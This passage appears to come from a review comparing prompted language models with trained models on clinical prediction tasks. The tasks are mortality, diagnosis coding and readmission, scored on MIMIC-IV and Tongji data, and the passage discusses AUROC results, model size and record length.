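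The comparison puts the prompted models at a disadvantage in two ways. They had only 4 to 7 billion parameters, because the researchers limited model size to suit typical hospital hardware. The researchers also scored only the final 0 or 1, not the probability behind it, so a model that predicted death too often got no credit for ranking patients well by risk. In Zhan and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, ranked cancer patients well even though it predicted far too many deaths.

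Among tasks that use clinical notes, trained models lead prompted ones most clearly on diagnosis. Grundmann and colleagues had about 330,000 notes in all, with an average of 10 to 18 diagnosis codes each. A trained model can learn from these which codes the hospital uses and how often. The prompted models date from 2024, and the data licence ruled out commercial ones, so a current model might narrow the 27-point gap. The prompted models already found a larger share of the rare codes than the trained ones, because a trained model sees very few cases of each. Training the small model took roughly as much computation as running a 70-billion-parameter model over the test notes once.

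### Prompted models and trained models on structured records

On structured records, trained models are still ahead when there are enough patients to train them on. Zhu and colleagues trained conventional models twice, once on ten patients and once on the full training set of 8,750 patients in Boston or 140 at Tongji. These are the best AUROCs from the preprint:

| Outcome | Prompted | Trained on ten patients | Trained on the full set |
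|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Boston | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.943 |
| Readmission or death within 30 days, Boston | 0.739 | 0.703 | 0.825 |
| Death, Tongji | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

For a team with almost no labelled patients, prompting is the better choice in Boston but not at Tongji, where a few laboratory values separate the patients so well that ten examples are enough to train a model.

How well prompting compares with a trained model depends heavily on how strong the trained model is. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, scored only 0.646 at predicting death in the Boston data after Zhu and colleagues trained it on all 8,750 patients. In *MedJev*, also on MIMIC-IV, XGBoost scored 0.902 on a harder version of the task, with predictions made 24 hours after admission. The two studies prepared their data differently, but GPT-4o's 0.860 is well above the first score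 and below the second, so comparing it with one or the other would lead to opposite conclusions about prompting.

*MedJev* beat XGBoost at predicting death in hospital, scoring 0.926, but its developers had already adapted the model on MIMIC notes, so the result doesn't reflect prompting alone. It did worse at predicting, from triage information, which emergency patients the hospital would admit, scoring 0.745 compared with 0.809 for a trained model. The risk of death is mostly a medical question, but admission also depends on a hospital's available beds and usual practices, which a model can learn only from local records.

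Small models often do little better than chance on structured data. In predicting death in the Boston data, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 0.52 with the basic prompt, while the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.54 with the basic prompt and 0.41 with the fuller one. The problem lies largely in the format of the record, since Gemma-3-4B scored 0.966 from discharge summaries but 0.635 from structured data. A summary describes what mattered during the stay, whereas with a structured record the model has to infer this from a long series of numbers.

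Those records are also long. *GLoC-EHR* found that writing out a patient's first 24 hours as text took 4,700 tokens on average, and a full stay took 12,800. For a tenth of patients, the full stay came to more than 48,000 tokens. Adding five such records as examples would be impractical for many models.

Prompting works least well for predicting readmission from structured data. Apart from DeepSeek-R1's 0.739 with the fuller prompt, scores in the preprint range from 0.50 to 0.67, and GPT-5 later reached only 0.657. Fully trained neural networks scored about 0.8 on the same patients. A hospital with thousands of past records can also use them to train a language model directly. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* did this by asking questions about earlier notes and taking the answers from later ones. The training improved the model's predictions without hand-labeled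 outcomes.
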